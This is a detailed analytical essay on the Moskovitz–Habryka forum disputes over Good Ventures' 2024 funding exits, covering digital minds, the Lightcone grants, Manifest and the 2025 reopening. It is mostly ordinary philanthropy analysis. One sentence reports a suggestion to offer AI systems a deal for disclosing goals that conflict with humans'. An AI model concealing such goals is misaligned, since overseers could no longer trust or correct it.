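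A commenter told Moskovitz that he seemed to have changed his story from reputation to limited energy. Moskovitz replied that he had understood the words after the "or" in Habryka's sentence to go beyond reputation, and had been pleased to see someone say so. He also said that his digital minds example was not about reputation. Habryka's later comments had persuaded him that Habryka meant only PR, so he thought he had been wrong to agree. Habryka replied that he had never meant only PR.

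The sentence can be read the way Moskovitz reads it, and his fear of retribution and doubts about insects have little to do with publicity. But he had mentioned the EA brand himself, and his worry that digital minds research gives people the wrong idea about AI safety is about reputation, even if not his own. Readers had good grounds for thinking that PR was one of his reasons, but they were wrong to treat it as the only one.

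If reputation was a reason for the exits, it was unclear how much they would protect it. One commenter said that almost all the bad press about EA in the past year was about areas Good Ventures was keeping, above all AI risk, or about FTX and billionaire philanthropy in general. The one possible exception was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EA had used for events. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would remain, but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". That modest claim is probably true, but if the areas he dropped had attracted little criticism, dropping them could not reduce it by much.

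Habryka replied that there would be less positive attention too. He thought unusual research had drawn other large donors to the field, and named Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, the technology entrepreneur behind The Navigation Fund. Moskovitz found it "pretty counterintuitive" that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. A few months later, The Navigation Fund rescued the animal grantees. Each man could cite this as support for his view, because a donor had appeared, as Moskovitz had hoped, but it was one Habryka had described as attracted by unusual ideas. Wild animal welfare had not previously been a priority for the fund, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*.

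Another commenter supported having more funders but doubted that it would help with reputation, because new ones might be less careful than Good Ventures. FTX had quickly funded projects that looked bad and had made everyone else in EA look bad too. Moskovitz answered that PR was too narrow a way to think about it. He wrote that spreading risky work across several funders "mitigates some of them, some of the time". His argument holds for stress and attention, which new funders would share. It is weaker for reputation, because by his own account having a second large foundation in the movement had not protected him, since outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'".

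Habryka also objected on moral grounds, writing that an EA community that did not ask whether "the minds we aim to control have moral value" had seriously lost its way. If AI systems can suffer, people might do enormous harm without noticing, and misunderstanding by some of the public is a poor reason not to investigate. Moskovitz did not dispute this. He counted digital minds "within the circle of moral concern" and said he had not meant to argue against the work. The work did not yet need much money, and he hoped it would find a funder who would also "engage with the intellectual and comms work". Good Ventures was already fully occupied with AI safety, on which he had argued in 2023 for spending more.

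That reply meets the objection only if another funder appears soon enough, and forum users disagreed about how soon that had to be. Gooen expected little or no AI suffering before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, and thought people would then have much better tools for studying the question. Someone answered that factory farming had become harder to undo once many people depended on it. Another commenter thought the research was also useful for safety, because people might be able to offer AI systems a deal for revealing that their goals conflict with ours. To make such an offer, they would need some idea of what the systems want.

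### Low conviction and the value of the work

Good Ventures had assured grantees that its decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". Moskovitz wrote in the forum thread that it left the areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential", which may contradict that assurance.

They can be if conviction means confidence. Someone might think there is only a one in ten chance that insects can suffer (an invented figure) and still believe that helping them does a lot of good on average, because there are so many of them. That person would consider the work valuable in expectation, as Moskovitz said he did, while expecting it to turn out to be pointless. They might be willing to fund the work on those terms but not to spend years defending it. The assurance also holds if it refers to how well the grantees did their jobs, which he never criticised when he discussed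 insects or digital minds.

The assurance is less convincing as a statement about causes. Moskovitz worried that money spent on insects would do more good if it were spent on chickens, which is a judgement about value. His remarks on digital minds fit the assurance much better, since he wanted the work to go ahead and objected only to funding it himself. Another donor considering taking over a cause would want to know whether he dropped it because he doubted it or because it wore him out. One commenter asked for this kind of explanation so that others could make informed decisions, but did not expect to get it.

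### The endowment and the Chesa Boudin case

A forum user suggested that Good Ventures could continue the funding without the strain by giving a large lump sum to a legally independent organisation and letting it choose the grants. If it funded something strange, Moskovitz could say that he had no control over the decision.

He answered that he had once proposed this himself, and that his team had "politely and quite correctly" told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse. The public would hold him and Tuna responsible for whatever followed from their decisions, even if other people made the choices in between. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a San Francisco district attorney who favoured fewer and shorter prison sentences and lost a recall election in June 2022. According to Moskovitz, people in the city "largely reviled" the couple for supporting Boudin. He had not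 voted for Boudin, or in the recall at all. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for "totally unrelated work", to a group that later backed Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

He did not name the group, but it was probably Real Justice PAC, which campaigns to elect reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy recommended $750,000 for it in October 2019, and the money went into an account that the group could use only outside California. Schoffstall (2022), in *Group bankrolled by Netflix CEO's wife pours six figures into efforts*, reported for Fox News that the group was sponsoring a committee opposing Boudin's recall. The committee's full name, given in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order*, includes the words "Sponsored by Real Justice PAC".

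If this is the right group, Moskovitz's account is accurate about where the money could go but incomplete. Open Philanthropy's *Real Justice PAC* page lists three earlier contributions, totaling $1.25 million, which the organization recommended that Tuna make personally in 2018 and 2019. The work was also more closely related to Boudin than Moskovitz suggested, because the grant was meant to help elect prosecutors with much the same aims in other places. People who held the couple responsible were right about the kind of politics the couple had funded, despite getting the details wrong.

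The case still supports his main point. Neither the restriction on how the group could use the money nor the two years between the grant and the recall campaign protected him. LittleSis, a crowd-edited database of connections among powerful people, lists him under the group's leadership and staff. An endowment would have distanced him further, since its trustees would have picked the groups, but angry voters probably would not have cared.

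Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect the couple's reputation, and he disliked using extra layers to hide a connection. He still wanted an endowment because it would create a funder who could decide independently, though he thought it was probably too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might come back to the idea in some years if real diversity of funding proved impossible. But an endowment would not have relieved him of his sense of responsibility. He cared about "where I believe my responsibility lies", which for him depended partly on where the money came from.

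Moskovitz preferred to find more donors for Open Philanthropy. He argued that his power over the organisation came from its lack of other funders, not from formal control, so new donors would make it independent. Habryka doubted this because he expected staff to keep Good Ventures' reputation in mind even when advising someone else, and he thought a new donor would do better to set up a separate institution. Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic, saying that many think tanks had started with a single funder and later advised several, although this took time.

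### The reopening in October 2025

Other funders did move into digital minds. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, a May 2025 forum post, Longview Philanthropy offered fellowships and project grants with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The subject had also become more respectable. According to the post, Anthropic devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its report on Claude 4 to the model's possible moral status.

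Habryka said in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything right of centre in American politics, a restriction that had not been on the forum user's list. Someone replied "This is false" without giving any evidence, and others cited a Norwegian think tank and some older grants for immigration policy and criminal justice. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre groups working on AI risk, but that promising projects were scarce. He was referring to all the funders Open Philanthropy advised, so Good Ventures might still have been unwilling to fund such groups.

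On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was "now open to supporting work that Open Phil recommends on digital minds". It would also consider "a wider range of recommendations" on right-of-centre AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. It would consider these only case by case. The phrase "wider range" implies that Good Ventures had been limiting right-of-centre grants, as Habryka had suspected.

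Berger did not explain the change. It fits Moskovitz's argument that a cause is less of a burden on each funder when several share it, but Moskovitz had also stopped running Asana that year and had more time to give. Berger did not consider it "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy was by then directing more money from other donors and could often find funding for good projects even if they did not suit Good Ventures. He did not mention insects, shrimp or wild animals in his update.

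## The dispute with Lightcone and his distance from the EA community

Good Ventures would also stop funding work that builds up the rationalist community, which ended its support for Lightcone Infrastructure. This exit was not on the forum user's list, but it caused the longest argument. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, argued about it with Moskovitz in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*.

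### Decoupling and who pays for the platform

Much of the argument was about decoupling, which means judging an idea separately from its associations and the people who hold it. Suppose a chemist with racist opinions designs a cheaper battery. Someone who decouples will test the battery and use it if it works, regardless of the chemist's opinions. Rationalists value this habit because unpopular people are sometimes right.

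Testing the chemist's battery is an easy decision, because it does little to promote his other opinions. Inviting him to speak at a conference is a harder one, because it gives him an audience and some respectability. Moskovitz objected to welcoming people in this way. He had come to see decoupling as "a kind of purity test", in which rationalists let in the most fringe people as long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. He preferred to concentrate on the true and contrarian views he thought most important.

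Habryka said this was a poor description of the community. He wrote that rationalists do not dismiss someone on one topic because of shunned opinions on another, but that this is very different from inviting everyone in, and that they are "extremely selective" about whom they respect in the long run. Another commenter thought LessWrong was about as edgy as the EA Forum, and that neither was very edgy. Moskovitz still regarded rationalists as "the force that actively makes room for it", even in spaces where they were guests. He wrote that he could not choose the EA community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

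He also had a more personal reason, which was that he no longer wanted to wake up to find somebody he loathed "getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". Habryka answered that institutions for open discussion, when they work, nearly always give a platform to people their founders despise. He found many LessWrong users despicable himself, but thought his job was to let others form their own beliefs. This is a good defence of how Habryka runs a forum, but Moskovitz could accept all of it without being obliged to fund one.

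### The Manifest festival

Commenters connected these remarks with a recent event, Manifest (2024). Its website described it as a festival for forecasting and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Manifold and Manifund hosted it from 7 to 9 June 2024 at Lighthaven, the venue Lightcone owns in Berkeley, California.

The Guardian published a critical article about it. In *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024), one of the organisers acknowledged inviting "a handful of controversial speakers" whom the newspaper and a reviewer on the EA Forum had called racist. The festival's website had listed 57 speakers, and most of the argument was about one, the political writer Richard Hanania. The organiser found some of Hanania's Twitter posts "quite distasteful" but thought his longer writing had more to offer, and asked critics to blame the organiser and not Lighthaven. An attendee's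 account, *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), describes a group who tested how receptive strangers were to racist ideas, for instance by saying they were interested in "demographics". The attendee also called the Guardian's article flawed.

A professional forecaster commented under the organiser's post that he stayed away from Manifest because of such guests. Someone who had been on Hanania's podcast replied that Hanania took arguments for prediction markets and against factory farming to right-wing readers who would not otherwise hear them. This commenter would rather the forecaster stayed away if he insisted on a choice between himself and Hanania. Inviting people regardless of their other opinions therefore keeps some guests away, which a funder might reasonably see as a drawback.

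Moskovitz did not say that Manifest prompted his decision, so the link is an inference. He came closest when replying to a commenter who guessed that he had Hanania in mind and said it was unfair to blame rationalists for Manifest. In his reply about "guest" spaces, he did not reject the guess, and he mentioned "another post on the forum from last week" as a stark example. But the festival ended only five days before Berger shared the announcement, and the affected grantees already knew by then, so Good Ventures had probably made most of the decision before the festival began at Lighthaven.

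### The blacklist charge

Habryka asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which both of them considered a priority. Habryka said Lightcone obviously worked on AI safety and had affected thousands of people in the field, yet Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it. To him this looked more like "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" than narrowing a list of priorities. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people may reach, and wanted the funder to look at whether they reasoned consistently and predicted accurately.

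Moskovitz felt this accused him of lying, because Good Ventures had presented the change as a matter of focus. He explained that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to cut back the areas that were causing problems, which in effect accepted the description of the change but not the word "blacklist". Habryka replied that the announcement should have made the blacklist clearer, but he would not have called it a lie.

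Before the exchange about lying, Habryka proposed that Moskovitz let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone was useful, or look into it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz answered that time "is precisely the problem". He said he could not know everyone in the community, and had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust people by default. He had begun by trying "to take a scalpel to the problem", but his impression of a project when he made a grant did not predict its outcome well enough. He added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either.

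Suppose one in ten grants to a community pays for something the donor cannot stand, and he cannot tell beforehand which one. He can avoid it only by refusing all ten, including the nine he would have been happy with. Moskovitz accepted this kind of loss, saying he preferred to "leave potential value on the table". He did not name the grants he had in mind, so it is hard to tell whether closer checking would have caught them.

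Habryka thought it should be enough to check the community's results, because if it was as flawed as Moskovitz believed, it would achieve little. But Moskovitz did not want to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if its work seemed to do good on average. This was an unusual position for a major EA donor, since EAs normally judge a grant by the good they expect from it. One forum user suggested that in this respect he was a virtue ethicist and not a utilitarian, because he thought answering for the consequences of his actions mattered in itself and did not want to keep funding things he did not endorse. Moskovitz said that endorsement explained some but not all of his thinking.

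Habryka also doubted that a donor has to defend everything he pays for. He pointed out that billionaires spend billions on yachts without explaining themselves or losing much influence. The comparison is weak, because a grant is meant to change something outside the donor's own life, and people who dislike the change have a reason to blame the donor. Moskovitz's experience over Chesa Boudin suggests that people do blame donors in such cases.

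They also disagreed about what the episode showed about donors. Habryka credited organisations such as LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with producing unusual research and helping to attract the other large donors. Moskovitz wrote that Habryka could have treated the affair as evidence of how his ideas struck people he might care about, but had instead concluded "no, it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka agreed that he should learn something from it, and said that in another context he would acknowledge the downside of having alienated Moskovitz.

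But he then said that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", a view he expected the vast majority of readers to reject. He thought that a funder who gets many things right and a few wrong can still do harm overall. His example was spending millions on growing EA and AI safety while neglecting the institutions that let people in those fields argue sensibly and coordinate. He compared this to a manager who hires too many people, doesn't train them, and is to blame when they ruin the company. The comparison explains how such spending could do harm, but not how much it had done or whether it outweighed the good. One reader complained that he had shown only why the grants were less than ideal.

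Moskovitz responded that he had long taken for granted that he would not live up to Habryka's values, and that he was "only trying to get back into integrity with" his own.

### More funders and a place on the board

The two men agreed that the field needed more funders. Habryka had worked on this for years through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps Tallinn give money away, and Lightspeed Grants, which he designed so that other donors could use it too. He said Open Philanthropy had refused to support these projects and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. A commenter asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid for programmes that already had a rich donor. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, and admitted that leaving these to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision".

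Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded him, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. When FTX appeared, he had felt more donors were coming. He wrote that "'Tomorrow, there will be more of us' doesn't feel true anymore".

They also agreed that Moskovitz's decisions had a chilling effect, with people avoiding things nobody had forbidden because they feared losing support. Moskovitz, who did not work in Open Philanthropy's office, said he trusted Habryka's reading of the people there over his own. He said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it, and Habryka offered to message him when he noticed examples. Moskovitz also asked Habryka to distinguish Open Philanthropy from its employees, because many of them agreed with Habryka and, as far as Moskovitz knew, nobody had lost a job over the change.

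They still disagreed about whether new donors would make Open Philanthropy independent of him. Moskovitz attributed his power to the lack of other funding. He said he "would be happy to leave the board even", or to expand it so that his non-controlling vote counted for less. The offer suggests he was not trying to hold on to power. But by his own argument it would have changed little, because staff who depended on his money would have had the same reasons to consider his wishes after he left.

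Habryka was relieved by the offer but not persuaded. He thought that if someone arrived with more than about $200 million, some staff should leave Open Philanthropy and set up the separate organisation he favoured, and the two could still share ideas. An anonymous commenter had heard that staff were told to stop working on certain areas rather than to look for other funding. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working in those areas with new donors, and in October 2025 he wrote that he expected to find money for the best projects even if they did not suit Good Ventures. This gives Moskovitz's prediction only mild support, because Berger was stating an expectation rather than reporting funding already found. It also leaves open whether Open Philanthropy's staff would feel free to recommend Lightcone to another donor.

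### What Lightcone lost

In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes at length from a fundraising report in which Lightcone described its losses and gave a budget for 2025. According to Lightcone, Good Ventures would no longer fund a project that did even a little "rationality community building", however strong the case for funding the rest of its work. Lightcone said the exact limits were still unclear, but that it seemed to be "solidly out". It believed that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

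Pollock puts Open Philanthropy's past support for Lightcone at more than $8 million. Good Ventures had therefore helped fund the owner of the hotel where Manifest took place, whether or not any of its money went into the building. Lightcone had bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it.

Lightcone had other financial troubles besides the loss of Good Ventures. Its yearly spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million, starting in 2023, before Moskovitz and Tuna announced their exits. The FTX Future Fund had been another of its three largest donors. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Open Philanthropy had also decided on its own to stop funding everything at Lightcone except LessWrong, after a funding request that Habryka dated to about spring 2023.

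The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued to support Lightcone, and individuals made up some of the difference. Buterin and McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023. The writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone also considered borrowing against a smaller building, worth about $1 million, next to Lighthaven, but banks were wary of such an unusual organisation. The two largest gifts show that Buterin and McCaleb valued this sort of work, as Habryka had said, though they might have valued it without any grant from Open Philanthropy.

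### Accountability in both directions

In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform* in March 2025, Gooen called for more clarity about how Open Philanthropy saw EA. He thought that many EAs considered themselves part of a community whose members look after one another, while Open Philanthropy treated them more as a source of recruits and useful ideas, and funded them when it expected a good return. Moskovitz replied that EAs shared the question of how to do the most good, but not an answer to it. He found the community "often specifically alien to me and my values".

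In this comment, he said that the community could not easily be accountable to its funder either. His examples were Bankman-Fried's podcasts and "the EA (or two?)" who seemed to have joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and "started laying waste to USAID", the American foreign aid agency. He said that people on Bluesky blamed EAs for the whole endeavour. The evidence for the DOGE example was thin. Another forum user found that one DOGE employee had a forum account and had mentioned effective altruism on a website, since deleted, but found no proof that a second employee was connected to effective altruism.

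Moskovitz's point does not depend on who worked at DOGE. In 2023 he had argued that nobody could define the EA community well enough to let it vote. EA has no membership list, so it cannot expel anyone, and a donor cannot stop a stranger from calling himself an EA.

Gooen believed that most EAs would not hold Open Philanthropy responsible for DOGE either. He thought the Bluesky threads contained significant inaccuracies and that many EAs would not let the threads influence large funding decisions. If avoiding criticism from certain groups mattered to Open Philanthropy, he wanted it to say so plainly. He also described an imbalance that helps explain the chilling effect. Open Philanthropy's staff can discuss EAs in private, so someone who annoys one of them might lose a grant and never find out why.

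An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who runs the forum did not recall anyone at Open Philanthropy asking her to change how she ran it, although she said her organisation's relationship with the funder was probably unusual. By May 2025 Moskovitz had deleted his forum account.

### Habryka's account in May 2025

That month Habryka criticised Open Philanthropy on a podcast with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, which neither they nor Habryka liked. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read out at the end.

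Habryka's main claim was that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka said that even a good project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

Some of this matches what Moskovitz and Berger had said. Moskovitz had written that he lacked the time to assess individual groups, and Berger that grants likely to take up much of Good Ventures' attention would need a stronger case. Staff could therefore expect trouble getting an exception, whatever Moskovitz's reasons. The claim about his motives is less certain. A LessWrong user objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly resisted the idea that reputation explained everything, and had said he could not divorce himself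 from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings while confirming the broad outline.

Habryka did not blame Moskovitz alone. When a listener took him to mean that Open Philanthropy would do well without the limits Good Ventures placed on it, he said he did not believe this. He thought its effect was probably harmful even apart from those limits, though he was much less confident of this, and guessed that it would do good if Karnofsky still ran it.

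On the EA Forum, a user who admitted to knowing little of the background offered another explanation for the break with Lightcone. This user thought Moskovitz objected mainly on moral grounds, because he believed racism was wrong and did not want to support it, even indirectly. The user argued that calling this a worry about reputation made a moral disagreement look like a lack of courage. Moskovitz had not put it in those terms, but his complaint about paying for the platform was about people he himself loathed, and he would have had that complaint even if nobody else learned where the money came from.
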